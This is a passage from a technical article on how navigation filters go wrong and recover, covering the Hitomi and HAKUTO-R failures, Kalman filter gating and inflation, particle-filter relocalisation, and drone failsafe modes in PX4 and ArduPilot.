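Meanwhile the wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Hitomi normally shed it with magnetic coils that push against the Earth's field, but the software needed the spacecraft's correct orientation to drive them. At the last contact, around 10:00, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. When they reached the limit a few minutes later, the software switched to a different safe mode, which used thrusters to stop the rotation and the sun sensor to find the Sun.

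This safe mode might well have saved the satellite if its settings had been right. In late February, an operator had copied negative numbers into a tool that required positive ones, and nobody checked the result in the simulator, so the thrusters sped up the spin. JAXA calculated that the bases of the solar panels would fail at a spin rate of about 150 degrees a second, and estimates that Hitomi broke up at around 10:40.

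### Limiting how long rejection can last

A single rejected reading is weak evidence against the belief, but hundreds in a row that agree with one another are much stronger. Both vehicles' software ignored that evidence. JAXA concluded that a satellite should not spend long rejecting its star tracker and relying on calculated angles.

PX4 has a rule of this kind for a drone's range finder. If the range finder is the only active source of height and its readings stay inconsistent for five seconds, the filter resets the height to match them. If another source, such as a barometer, is also active, the filter marks the range finder as faulty and uses the other source.

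The first part of this rule would have corrected the HAKUTO-R lander, because inertial sensors only feed the prediction and don't count as a source of height. Even with a five-minute limit, Hitomi would have accepted the star data again by about 04:20, when it was less than 4 degrees off target.

But a reset relies on the sensor, which may itself be faulty. ispace's next lander, RESILIENCE, crashed in June 2025, and the company traced the crash to the rangefinder hardware (ispace, 2025). The lander obtained valid measurements too late to slow down, and the newsletter Moon Monday reports that the readings became correct only about a kilometre above the surface. A time limit that forced the earlier readings into the filter could have made matters worse. Company officials said the software fixes made after the first crash had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed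 ispace's Mission 2* (2025).

PX4 offers two settings for satellite positioning, and each fails in a different way. The automatic setting treats satellite data as generally reliable and resets to them if the drone has no other source of position. If a pilot turns on satellite positioning in mid-flight and the signal is faulty, the drone may adopt the false position. The dead-reckoning setting avoids resets as long as the drone has another estimate of its position or velocity. This setting resists the faulty signal, but it labels a valid signal as faulty if the drone's own estimate has drifted too far. Neither setting can detect a signal that is wrong when the drone starts up, because the drone has no earlier position to compare it with.

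Carpenter and D'Souza recommend letting operators override the gate, using a command for each type of measurement with three settings: apply the gate, always reject, or always accept. Such a command could have helped Hitomi's operators during their three short contacts with the turning satellite, but only if somebody had first recognised the problem.

### Independent sensors and voting

A sensor that played no part in forming the belief can help settle the disagreement, even if it is not very accurate. JAXA recommends using measured sunlight and generated power to detect a wrong orientation when star data are unavailable. Hitomi's power had fallen by 05:49, nearly five hours before the satellite broke up. The designers had also considered switching to safe mode whenever the Sun left a 41-degree field of view. The satellite would have crossed that limit in about two hours if its panels had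 started out facing the Sun, about four hours before the wheels reached their own limit.

Carpenter and D'Souza describe a similar use for a backup orbit prediction, which a spacecraft can carry forward without new measurements and compare with the filter's estimate. A prediction accurate only to tens of kilometres was sufficient for some missions.

A radar altimeter could have served as the HAKUTO-R lander's independent sensor, since it would have shown the same 3 km rise. A terrain map would have been better, because the filter could have used it to predict the rise.

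The rangefinder's own readings also contained useful evidence. PX4 can compare the rate at which a rangefinder's measured distance changes with the drone's estimated vertical speed. If they disagree, it rejects the rangefinder until they have agreed for at least a second while the drone moves vertically at 0.5 m/s or more. A constant 3 km offset would not affect this test. PX4 runs the test only when the drone is not moving horizontally, because moving over uneven ground also changes the measured distance. The test therefore could not have shown that the lander's rangefinder was working at the crater rim. It could have done so during the final upright descent, but by then the lander may not have had enough fuel to descend another 5 km.

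With three or more sensors of the same type, the software can take a vote. If two altimeters read 5 km and 0 km, the software can tell only that one of them is wrong. If a third reads 5 km, the median is 5 km and the 0 km reading is the outlier. On drones with at least three inertial units, PX4 uses the median to isolate a faulty one faster. Voting fails if most of the sensors share a fault, as three gyroscopes of the same model might when they warm up together. It also fails if the software still rejects the winning value for being too far from its old estimate. Three laser rangefinders on the lander would have agreed with one another, but the software could have rejected all three readings.

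Hitomi had two star trackers but was using only one on 26 March, because engineers had not finished adjusting them. JAXA believes the bias would have settled if the two had pointed at different parts of the sky and at least one had kept tracking. The planned two-tracker setup would not have given this protection, because the software would have ignored both trackers whenever either was unavailable.

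### Running several filters at once

Software can run several filters on different combinations of sensors instead of comparing raw readings. In PX4, a drone with two inertial units and two magnetometers can run four filters, one for each pairing. A selector compares the filters' innovations, the differences between their predictions and their sensor readings, and uses the most consistent filter. If one inertial unit suddenly develops a bias, the two filters that use it should produce larger innovations than the other two. By default, PX4 runs only one filter and switches sensors when data stop arriving, which gives much less protection against a sensor that keeps sending wrong values. Running more filters takes more computing power. PX4 allows up to 16 in theory, but its developers report tests with four on a typical flight processor.

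Such a selector could have chosen wrongly on the HAKUTO-R lander, because a filter that used only inertial sensors would have had no altitude innovations and so would have appeared perfectly consistent. A selector therefore has to count missing and rejected readings against a filter. It would have had a different weakness on Hitomi, because several filters that shared one star tracker and the same high-gain reset would all have stuck at a similar false bias.

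Parallel filters are most useful when they don't all depend on the part that fails. PX4 guards against bad magnetometer readings by running a group of small filters that estimate the drone's heading from inertial and satellite velocity data, without using the magnetometer or any earlier heading. If the drone loses navigation after take-off because its heading is wrong, the main filter switches to the backup heading and stops using the magnetometer. Hitomi could have had a similar backup, since a star tracker can measure orientation without the gyroscopes.

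### Solution separation and protection levels

Aviation has developed the most systematic form of this comparison. A satellite receiver must solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. A fifth can reveal that the signals disagree, and a sixth can help identify the faulty one. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Quartararo and Langel trace such methods for detecting a single faulty satellite to 1988. They describe a later version, advanced RAIM, which uses a method called solution separation to compare positions calculated from different subsets of the signals.

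For example, four independent sensors, each with a typical error of 10 cm, might place a robot at 10.02, 9.95, 10.04 and 10.80 m along a corridor, for an average of 10.20 m. The software leaves out one reading at a time and checks how far the average moves. For sensors that are working properly, the variance of that movement is 0.01 × (1/3 − 1/4) m², which gives a standard deviation of 2.9 cm.

| Reading left out | Average of the other three | Distance from full average | Distance in standard deviations |
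|---|---|---|---|
| 10.02 m | 10.26 m | 6.1 cm | 2.1 |
| 9.95 m | 10.29 m | 8.4 cm | 2.9 |
| 10.04 m | 10.26 m | 5.4 cm | 1.9 |
| 10.80 m | 10.00 m | 19.9 cm | 6.9 |

If the alarm threshold is four standard deviations, only the last row exceeds it. The software drops the 10.80 m reading and uses 10.00 m.

The same comparison can bound the errors that the alarm misses. A protection level is a distance that the position error will exceed without an alarm only with a stated, very small probability. A filter's covariance normally assumes that every sensor is healthy, whereas a protection level allows for undetected faults. If one of the four sensors is faulty, the average of the other three is still sound, and therefore:

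error of full average ≤ distance between the averages + error of the sound average

When there is no alarm, the first term is at most 4 × 2.9, or about 11.5 cm. The average of three healthy readings has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm and is wrong by more than 22.5 cm only once in 10,000 times. Adding 11.5 cm and 22.5 cm gives a protection level of 34 cm. If each sensor independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the risk of an undetected error larger than 34 cm is at most about one in ten million. More than half of that maximum is the chance of two sensors failing together, in which case the 34 cm bound does not hold.

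Operators compare the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error a manoeuvre can tolerate. This robot could drive down a corridor with 50 cm to spare on each side, but it should not use these sensors to pass through a doorway with 20 cm to spare, even if all four readings agree perfectly.

On the HAKUTO-R lander, solution separation would have revealed the 3 km gap but not its cause, because the lander was comparing only one rangefinder with its inertial estimate. The inertial estimate would also have become less reliable over time, a limit that Quartararo and Langel note for all such comparisons. But an error bound that allowed for either the rangefinder or the inertial estimate being wrong would have been at least 3 km, so the software should not have treated the lander as being on the ground.

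Hitomi's software compared the star tracker with the gyroscopes, but it used the result only to reject the star data. The same comparison could have raised an alarm within minutes. A protection level might not have helped, because it covers only the faults that engineers have listed, with the probabilities they have assigned. Hitomi's gyroscopes were healthy, and the false bias came from the filter's reset. Quartararo and Langel found few versions of solution separation that cover faults in a filter's motion model or in sensors other than satellite receivers.

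## Widening the belief and finding the true state again

Once the software has decided that the belief is wrong and the sensor is sound, it has to give new readings enough influence to correct the estimate. The corridor robot is 30 cm from where its filter places it, the stated standard deviation is 1 cm, and each reading moves the estimate by about 3 mm. The simplest repair is to raise P from 0.0001 to 0.09 m² (a standard deviation of 30 cm). The gain becomes 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9, and the next reading moves the estimate by 27 cm. That leaves an error of 3 cm, which is well within the new stated standard deviation of 9.5 cm.

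Engineers call this covariance inflation. It also widens the gate, because S is now 0.1 m² and a threshold of 10.83 accepts innovations up to 1.04 m. The robot that someone had moved by 1 m would accept its next reading, instead of rejecting readings for about 50 minutes.

The drawback is that the filter now follows bad readings too. A faulty reading that is 1 m off passes the widened gate and moves the estimate 90 cm towards it, whereas the old gate would have discarded it.

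### Inflating once, at every step, or completely

The effect of a single inflation fades quickly. In the corridor, the gain is 0.9 for the first reading, 0.47 for the second and about 0.1 by the tenth. This suits a robot that someone has nudged once, but if the motion model is always slightly wrong, the belief has to be widened continually.

One option is to add more process noise at every step. With 1 cm of added uncertainty per step instead of 1 mm, the gain settles near 0.095, and the filter halves an error in about seven readings instead of 70. But sensor noise also affects the estimate more. If the robot's motion is as predictable as before, the estimate's typical error in ordinary driving grows from 1 cm to about 2.2 cm.

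Another option, fading memory, multiplies P at every step by a factor λ slightly larger than 1. With no other process noise, the corridor filter's gain settles at 1 − 1/λ. This is 0.0099 when λ is 1.01, the same gain as in the original example, and 0.09 when λ is 1.1. Each reading has 1/λ times the weight of the one after it, so when λ is 1.1, a reading 24 steps old has about a tenth of the newest one's weight. *Scaled unscented transform Gaussian sum filter* (2010) suggests that this exponential forgetting may explain why regular inflation protects filters against divergence.

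Engineers can also apply the factor to only part of the state. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a camera-based filter whose sensor model treats measurement errors as independent, although they are correlated over time and with one another. The filter's stated uncertainty therefore shrinks too far. After each prediction, the filter multiplies the variances of the five quantities that describe the relative orbit by λ and leaves the orientation variances unchanged. It multiplies the covariances between the two groups by √λ, which preserves the correlations between them.

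Multiplying the variance does little where it is already close to zero. An ensemble Kalman filter computes its covariance from a limited number of simulated states, so it may have no variance at all in some directions, and multiplying cannot create any. *A unified framework for the analysis of accuracy and stability* (2024), a mathematical study of filters for fluid flow, finds that multiplication does not help this filter achieve accuracy, and analyses an added term instead.

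A full reset discards the old belief. It is the limiting case of inflation, because as P grows, the gain approaches 1 and the estimate becomes the sensor reading, with the sensor's standard deviation of 10 cm. A reset works for a large displacement if the sensor measures position directly. But a drone's filter would also lose its estimates of gyroscope drift and wind unless the software resets only the position. The new belief is also based on very few readings. Hitomi's false gyroscope bias arose this way, when the star tracker lost its lock just after a high-gain reset.

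### When inflation makes the estimate worse

The corridor has one unknown and a sensor that measures it. With several unknowns, inflation can do harm in directions that the sensors barely measure.

Takayama, Urakubo and Tamaki (*Novel Process Noise Model for GNSS Kalman Filter*, 2021) studied this for satellite receivers among tall buildings, where software that rejects reflected signals may be left with satellites in only a narrow strip of sky. They simulated a stationary receiver with one satellite overhead and four low ones along a line from north-east to south-west, and ran the filter 1,000 times. With the correct process noise, the position errors were 3.48 times as large across that line as along it. When they added the same extra process noise in every direction, the ratio rose to 4.22.

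Their analysis shows why. For a small addition, the share of the added variance that remains after the next update is roughly:

share remaining ≈ 1 / (1 + J × P)²

Here P is the predicted variance in one direction, and J is how much information the readings carry about it (1/R for a single direct sensor). If P is 1 m² and J is 1, the update removes three quarters of the added variance. If J is only 0.01, 98% of the added variance stays, and more accumulates at the next step. Takayama and colleagues therefore choose the added noise separately for each direction, so that no variance can grow by more than a set amount per step.

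Engineers can instead raise R, the stated sensor noise. In the corridor, setting R to 0.09 m² lowers the NIS of the 30 cm innovation to 1, so the reading passes the gate. But the gain falls to 0.0011, so the reading moves the estimate by only a third of a millimetre. Raising R does not bring a lost robot back, but it is the right repair when the stated noise is wrong.

*FusionCore* reports such a case, using recordings from a robot on a university campus. The robot's satellite receiver stated an error of 3 m, but on one day 5% of the positions were more than 46.6 m out. Another filter, which used the 3 m figure unchanged, rejected valid positions and relied on the wheels instead. The same filter worked correctly on a day when the stated error was accurate. FusionCore raises R, and so widens its gate, when the innovations are larger than the stated noise can explain.

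*Equivariant Symmetries for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) takes a similar approach to sudden shifts in individual satellite position readings. The filter keeps the reading but enlarges S in the direction of the innovation until the NIS is below 1. A brief glitch then has little effect on the estimate, while a lasting shift gradually draws it towards the new position.

### Adding random particles

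Inflation still leaves a belief with one peak. If somebody carries the robot to another room and its laser scan fits several places, the robot needs a particle filter, and its software has to put particles in those places.

The usual way to do this is augmented Monte Carlo localisation. Gamallo, Regueiro and colleagues (2010), in *Omnivision-based KLD-Monte Carlo Localization*, credit it to Gutmann and Fox and use it in a museum robot. At each update, the software uses the particles' average likelihood, the same figure that reveals a kidnapping, to update two running averages, one slow and one fast:

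slow ← slow + α_slow × (average likelihood − slow)

fast ← fast + α_fast × (average likelihood − fast)

probability of a random particle = max(0, 1 − fast / slow)

When the software draws the next set of particles, it gives each one that probability of being a random pose from anywhere in the map's free space, and draws the rest by ordinary resampling. As long as readings fit as well as usual, the two averages are about equal and the software adds few or no random particles.

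Suppose both averages stand at 0.8 when someone moves the robot, and the likelihood drops to 0.1 and stays there. With rates of 0.001 and 0.1, the averages change as follows.

| Updates since the move | Fast average | Slow average | Probability of a random particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.799 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.793 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.104 | 0.766 | 0.86 |
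| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.357 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.26 |

If a random particle lands near the robot's true pose, it fits the readings much better than the others, and resampling soon produces many copies of it. The fast average then recovers, and the software stops adding random particles. If no particle lands well, the slow average sinks towards the new level, so the software adds fewer and fewer random particles even though the robot is still lost, as the last two rows show. At ten updates a second, 3,000 updates take five minutes.

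Robots running the standard software may lack this protection. Nav2's *configuring amcl*, the documentation for the localisation module of ROS 2's navigation package, lists a default of zero for both rates, so the averages never change and the module never injects a particle. The same page suggests 0.001 and 0.1 as good values. A newer library, Beluga, uses these values by default, according to ROS's *Struct AmclParams*.

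### How rarely a random guess lands well

On an empty floor of 50 by 50 m, a particle placed at random has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of landing within 0.5 m of the robot, since a circle of that radius covers 0.79 of the 2,500 m². Its heading must also be right, and a random heading has a 1 in 12 chance of being within 15 degrees of the true one. About 2.6 random particles in 100,000 meet both conditions.

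With 1,000 random particles, the chance that at least one lands close enough to the robot's true pose is 2.6%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 114,000 particles. A filter that keeps 1,000 particles but replaces 57% of them with new random ones at each update should get its first close enough particle after about 67 updates on average, or seven seconds at ten updates a second. But an accurate sensor requires a closer guess. If a particle has to be within 0.25 m and 7.5 degrees of the true pose, successful guesses are eight times rarer.

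The museum experiment took place in a smaller space, a hall of 27 by 7 m in A Coruña, Spain. Visitors often surrounded the robot and blocked its view at laser height, so Gamallo and colleagues used a fisheye camera to locate it by the ceiling lights. After 30 images, they switched the input to data from a different location. At one image a second, the software recovered the heading within two or three images and the position within 12 to 14. Starting without a position estimate took about as long, because the lights look alike and several positions fit at first. The software also recovered every time they repeated the test on other routes.

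Their software also changes the number of particles. It began tracking with 3,000 and soon needed fewer than 100, then used more whenever the particles spread out over the map. It still worked when the camera was completely blocked in every seventh image or less often. With more frequent blackouts, resampling became practically random because every particle fitted equally badly, and the best ones could disappear.

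*Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* tested injection on a simulated drone with four range sensors and 100 particles. Two seconds into a flight in a two-room office, the simulation instantly moved the drone elsewhere. A plain particle filter took 16.9 seconds to recover, and the version with injection took 2.9. The kidnapping lasted ten seconds, so the plain filter recovered about seven seconds after it ended. This was a single scenario, and the simulator supplied the exact heading, so injected particles only had to match the drone's position. With random headings, only about one in 12 would also have pointed within 15 degrees of the right direction.

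Injection can increase the position error when nobody has moved the robot. In simulated flights around a 10 by 10 m room with moving obstacles, a plain particle filter had a mean error of 12 cm on a square route, compared with 73 cm with injection. In a replay of sensor data from a real drone, injection raised the error from 9.6 to 18.6 cm. An obstacle that crosses a beam lowers the likelihood just as a kidnapping does, so the software scatters particles.

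The settings made this worse. With a fast rate of 0.9 and the starting values in the table above, one bad update would have raised the injection probability to 0.79, but a cap limited it to 0.3. The reported position is the average of all the particles, including the new ones, so 30 random particles out of 100 pull it nearly a third of the way towards the middle of the map.

The full method avoids most of these false alarms by first discarding beams that do not fit the map, judged from the drone's previous estimated position. With the full method, the mean error on the square route falls to about 5 cm. If the previous estimate is badly wrong, however, the software may reject all four beams. It then has no likelihood to average and injects nothing, so it can get stuck like a gate that rejects every reading. The paper suggests counting such updates and temporarily accepting all beams after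 several in a row.

### Letting the sensor propose the pose

Sensor-based resetting places new particles at poses that would explain the latest reading, rather than at random. Suppose a robot's camera recognises a particular office door straight ahead and measures its distance as 3 m. The robot must then be on a half-circle around the door and facing it. About one guess in nine along that half-circle is within 0.5 m and 15 degrees of the robot's true pose, compared with 2.6 in 100,000 for random guesses over the whole floor. If the robot has mistaken one door for another, all the new particles are in the wrong place.

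Thrun and colleagues call both kinds of injection mathematically questionable, because the particles no longer represent the probabilities that follow from the motion and sensor models. Their mixture method produces most particles the usual way, by moving old particles and weighting them by how well they match the sensor reading. It produces the rest in reverse, by guessing a pose from the reading and weighting it by how likely it is given the previous belief and the measured movement.

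Thrun and colleagues report that this method recovered from kidnapping faster than any earlier version and worked with as few as 50 particles. They tested it in simulation and on data from Minerva, a robot that gave tours of a Smithsonian museum for two weeks in 1998. The method needs a sensor model that works backwards from a reading to likely poses. Such a model is easy to build for the office door, but a laser scan has no simple inverse, so they had to learn one from data beforehand.

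Their objection concerns the approximation. Bayes' rule can deal with kidnapping if the motion model allows for it. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, that somebody carries the robot to a random pose on the 50 by 50 m floor. The region around the true pose then starts with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. If each independent reading is 90 times more likely from that region than from the old one, six readings make it the more likely place. An exact calculation would find the robot in less than a second. A filter with 1,000 particles will almost certainly have none in such an improbable region, so it needs injection to put one there.

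### Searching the whole map

Some recent methods leave the tracking filter aside and search the map for poses that fit the present readings. Engineers call this relocalisation.

Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), in *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, use 16 distance readings to locate a robot. Their software starts with one box that contains every possible pose (position and heading). It counts how many of the 16 distances could end at a wall for some pose in the box. If too few could, it discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box into eight and checks each one the same way, until the remaining boxes are small enough to serve as candidate poses. Because people and furniture block some beams, it requires only 80% of the distances to fit near a wall and 70% elsewhere. If the true pose meets that threshold, the search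 always keeps a candidate close to it.

The software repeats the whole search with each new set of readings, so it doesn't need to detect a kidnapping. It gives more weight to candidates that agree with earlier candidates and the robot's measured movement since then.

Bilevich and colleagues compared this with nav2-amcl, the ROS 2 particle filter. They carried a small wheeled robot to ten places in each of three environments, with people nearby and some furniture moved. They started nav2-amcl's global search as soon as they put the robot down, so its default injection setting cannot explain the results. With both methods, the robot crept forward until the software settled on one pose.

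| Environment | nav2-amcl | Repeated map search |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 20 m² | 7 of 10, in 59 s on average | 10 of 10, in under 1 s |
| Flat, 70 m² | 2 of 10, in 57 s | 10 of 10, in 12.3 s |
| Office floor, 600 m² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, in 15.7 s |

Nav2-amcl does worse in larger environments, as one would expect from random guesses. Of two thousand random particles, six or seven would land within 0.5 m and 15 degrees of the robot's true pose in the laboratory, about two in the flat and usually none on the office floor. The test used only ten placements per environment, and the winning method's inventors ran it, but the difference between ten successes and none is too large to be luck.

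A robot can sometimes relocalise without moving. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this from a single laser scan. The software spreads candidate positions over the part of the map the robot can reach, about one per square metre. It calculates the scan the robot would see at each position and ranks the positions by a rough comparison with the real scan. It then takes the positions in batches, best first, tries 32 headings at each position, and aligns the most promising poses more precisely, stopping when one fits well enough.

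Tests of the method covered eight places in each of two buildings, with 20 attempts per place and a 30-second limit. The robot had a cheap processor and a laser that covered 220 degrees. A pose counted as correct if it was within 0.5 m and 30 degrees. The method succeeded in 83% of attempts in a building with varied rooms and 86% in one with long corridors, usually in under 1.6 seconds. A particle filter with 8,000 particles had average success rates of about 16% and 6% in the same buildings. Particle filters have particular trouble locating a stationary robot, because each new reading repeats the last and doesn't help distinguish places that look alike.

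The averages include two places where the new method succeeded in only 10% and 5% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to surroundings that look the same in a single scan. Even a complete search took only about two seconds, so most of these failures were probably wrong poses rather than timeouts. In the corridor building, searching every candidate succeeded slightly less often than stopping early (83% against 86%), perhaps because a longer search also finds more wrong poses that match the scan.

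### Returning to normal work

A robot should therefore not resume work just because one pose has the best score. Two identical meeting rooms may fit a scan equally well, and a good belief would keep a cluster of particles in each, but random resampling can eliminate one cluster by chance. With 100 particles and the simplest resampling method, this takes about 140 rounds on average. At ten rounds a second, the robot becomes certain of its room after about 14 seconds without having learnt anything, and it is wrong half the time. More careful resampling slows the loss of clusters, as does adding particles while several places remain possible.

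The robot can move to get the missing information. If only one of two rooms has a cupboard around the corner, the robot can drive to where its laser would detect it. A reading that is 90 times more likely in one room than in the other raises the robot's confidence from 50% to about 99%. Zhang and colleagues note that moving takes time and adds risk in unknown surroundings, so it makes sense to search without moving first and to move only if several poses remain possible.

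A robot should confirm a pose with different evidence from the evidence that suggested it, because a second scan from the same spot contains the same ambiguity as the first. Readings taken after driving several metres are a better test, as are readings from a sensor that wasn't used in the search.

Berntzen and colleagues give unusually specific rules for their simulated robot, which follows a painted line with a camera. When it loses the line, it turns on the spot for up to two seconds while searching for a wider range of colours. If that fails, it drives back towards a place where it recently detected the line and turns again, for up to three rounds. The wider range makes false detections more likely, so the software confirms the line only after five consecutive frames show a large enough patch in the lower part of the image, which excludes ceiling reflections. The robot then pauses for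 0.6 seconds before driving on. It recovered in 86.6% of 119 trials, with a median time of 3.26 seconds.

Five frames take only a quarter of a second, and a reflection on the floor may easily last that long, in which case the extra frames add little. They would help much more if false detections were independent. At a rate of 10% per frame, five in a row would then happen once in 100,000 attempts.

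The software must also restart the tracking filter with an uncertainty that reflects the likely error in the new pose. Zhang and colleagues accept a pose up to 0.5 m from the true position. If the filter restarted from such a pose with a standard deviation of 1 cm, it would be as overconfident as the corridor robot was at the start.

Finally, the controllers have to tolerate a jump in the estimate. Any program that calculates speed from successive positions would interpret the 27 cm correction in the corridor, made within a tenth of a second, as a speed of 2.7 m/s. The line-following robot steers by both the line's offset from the image centre and how fast that offset changes. If the line reappears halfway to the edge of the image after a previous offset of zero, the rate of change contributes more than twice as much turning as the offset itself. Limits on wheel speed and the pause before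 driving again both help.

Many robots handle this with two sets of coordinates. One is based on wheel motion and changes smoothly but drifts, and the other is fixed to the map. After relocalising, Bilevich and colleagues' software changes only the conversion between the two. Obstacle avoidance and speed control can keep using the smooth coordinates, while the route planner uses the corrected position on the map. If a hovering drone's position estimate jumps by 3 m, the drone will lurch 3 m sideways to get back to its target unless the software shifts the target by the same amount. After that shift, the drone can fly to the intended spot at normal speed.

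## Falling back to behaviour that needs less knowledge

Relocalising can take from a fraction of a second to a minute, and meanwhile the robot has to behave safely with a position estimate it cannot trust. A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait, but a drone has to keep flying or land.

The main design rule is that a fallback must not depend on the estimate that has failed. If the corridor robot has lost track of its position, driving back to the charging station is a poor fallback because planning the route requires that position. Stopping is better because it needs only working brakes. Hitomi's thruster safe mode followed this rule by using a sensor to find the Sun.

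### A ladder of flight modes

Designers can arrange fallbacks in order, so that each needs less knowledge than the one before. PX4's *Mode Requirements* lists the estimates that the autopilot's flight modes depend on. The table gives the main estimates for a multicopter, a drone that hovers on several rotors. Attitude means the drone's orientation, and every mode that needs it also needs the rate of rotation.

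| Mode | What the drone does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its home position | Home position, accurate position on the Earth, height, attitude |
| Hold | Hovers on the spot | Accurate position on the Earth, height, attitude |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Rough position relative to its starting point, height, attitude |
| Descend | Stays level and sinks | Attitude |
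| Termination | Turns off its controllers and may release a parachute | Nothing |

Hovering needs almost as much knowledge as flying home, even though it sounds more cautious. If a faulty satellite signal makes the estimated position drift east at 1 m/s, a drone in Hold will fly west at 1 m/s to keep that estimate constant.

Descend avoids this by not controlling horizontal position, and PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)* warns that the drone drifts with the wind. A plane cannot descend vertically, so it circles at a fixed bank angle and loses 0.5 m of height a second, according to PX4's *Descend Mode (Fixed-Wing)*. Descending from 100 m takes 200 seconds, in which time a 5 m/s wind would carry the plane a kilometre.

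### How PX4 moves down the ladder

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes when the autopilot triggers its position-loss failsafe, an automatic fallback. PX4 treats the position as invalid when too much time has passed since the filter last used a measurement of speed or horizontal position. On hovering vehicles, it also does so when the filter's estimate of horizontal uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The failsafe starts one second after the position becomes invalid. Before version 1.16, users could set this delay.

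The uncertainty threshold would miss an overconfident filter like the displaced corridor robot's. The timeout is more useful against a false belief because readings that the gate rejects do not count as used. However, the filter may reset to the rejected satellite data before the position becomes invalid. PX4 can also compare two satellite receivers directly and raise an alarm if they disagree by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically for two seconds in flight. By default, the alarm produces only a warning.

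PX4's response depends on whether a person is flying. If a pilot is steering a multicopter in Position mode, PX4 switches to Altitude mode, which holds the height and leaves the pilot to correct sideways drift. If PX4 has no height estimate, it switches to Stabilized mode. If the drone is flying itself, or the pilot's control link has failed too, PX4 tries Return, then Land, then Descend.

Before version 1.16, Descend needed a valid height estimate as well. *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a thread on PX4's forum, describes a drone that had none. A team was testing it indoors on a safety rope. It had no satellite position, the team had turned off the use of its barometer, and the external vision system that should have supplied its height was sending no valid data. When the drone lost its link to the remote control, PX4 tried to return home, but neither Return nor any gentler mode could run,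 so it stopped the motors. A PX4 developer replied that Descend no longer needs a height estimate. A drone in the same situation could therefore now come down under attitude control.

Stopping the motors can still be the better choice for an unpiloted drone with a parachute, and the development version of PX4 lets users choose termination instead of Descend.

Descend mode still needs an attitude estimate, and a false one can be worse than none. In *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a user reports that a hovering drone's estimated roll jumped to about 170 degrees, although nobody saw it tilt. The estimate exceeded a 60-degree limit, so PX4 cut the motors and the drone fell. Others in the thread suspected a failed motor, and nobody settled the cause. But if the user is right, PX4 used a false estimate to trigger a fallback that needs no estimate to carry out. The development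 version now compares the drone's tilt with its target tilt, and by default waits one second instead of 0.3 before acting. These changes help with a brief glitch but not with a lasting error.

### What ArduPilot does

ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a different trigger for multicopters. The autopilot calculates three numbers, called variances, for the compass, position and velocity, and acts when any two stay above a threshold for one second. These numbers rise when sensors disagree, for example when the satellite position jumps but the accelerometers register no sudden acceleration. A Kalman filter's real variance does not respond to such disagreement, so ArduPilot's trigger is closer to an NIS test and can catch a filter whose estimate is wrong even though its variance is low.

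Users can set the threshold between about 0.6 and 1.0. With a high setting, a drone following a false position will fly further before the failsafe stops it, but with a low one, an aggressive manoeuvre may trigger an unwanted landing.

In manual modes that do not use satellite positioning, the drone carries on as before, but the pilot cannot switch to an autonomous mode until the problem clears. In modes that need a position, the drone lands by default. The software controls the rate of descent, and the pilot can still steer by tilting the drone. Users can instead set the drone to give a warning, hover at constant height, or land even from the manual Stabilize mode.

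The filter also responds to a satellite glitch by resetting to the satellite data after rejecting them for about seven seconds. Since the failsafe needs only one second to trigger, a drone can be descending before the filter resets.

ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* adds a step between normal flight and landing. About 7 to 10 seconds after losing its satellite signal, the drone heads home by dead reckoning, which means extrapolating its position from measured motion. It lands if it has not arrived within a set time. This partly breaks the design rule, because the drone still navigates with the filter that triggered the alarm. It works only while the filter's remaining information is good enough, which is about 30 seconds according to a reply to manavgandhi17 in *Dead Reckoning Stops Early Due to EKF Failsafe*. If the filter's estimate of the drone's tilt is off by 1 degree, part of gravity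 is counted as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 m/s². Uncorrected, this produces a position error of 77 m after 30 seconds and 308 m after a minute.

Landing depends on an estimated climb rate, which strong vibration can corrupt. In *Flyaway upon EKF Failsafe*, a user reports that a drone switched to landing mode but climbed rapidly and left its permitted area. A reply pointed to heavy vibration. ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe* explains that vibration can push accelerometers beyond their measuring range and, in severe cases, send a drone upwards at full throttle. When the innovations indicate this problem for a second, the software keeps the same flight mode but estimates the climb rate with a simpler filter, which is less accurate but more resistant to vibration. It also stops using acceleration to control height. This protection had already activated in the user's case, so it is not always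 enough.

According to the plane edition of ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot in fixed-wing flight replaces a bad filter solution with the attitude from a simpler estimator, called DCM, and takes no failsafe action. A plane with its wings level can keep flying without knowing its position, whereas a hovering drone tilted by even 1 degree starts to accelerate sideways. For planes that can also hover, the failsafe therefore applies only in hovering modes that need a position. It lands the aircraft if it is flying an automatic mission, and otherwise holds the height and gives the pilot control of the tilt.

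### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture is control engineers' general scheme for this kind of fallback. An advanced controller does the normal work, a simpler, trusted controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) presents this as one form of runtime assurance, which means checking and overriding a controller while it operates. Its example is Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The trusted controller in Auto GCAS is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

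The monitor has to switch before it is too late for the trusted controller to help. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as one from which the trusted controller, if it takes over, will keep the system within its limits for good. For some systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable region as an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. For a balancing machine, it might be:

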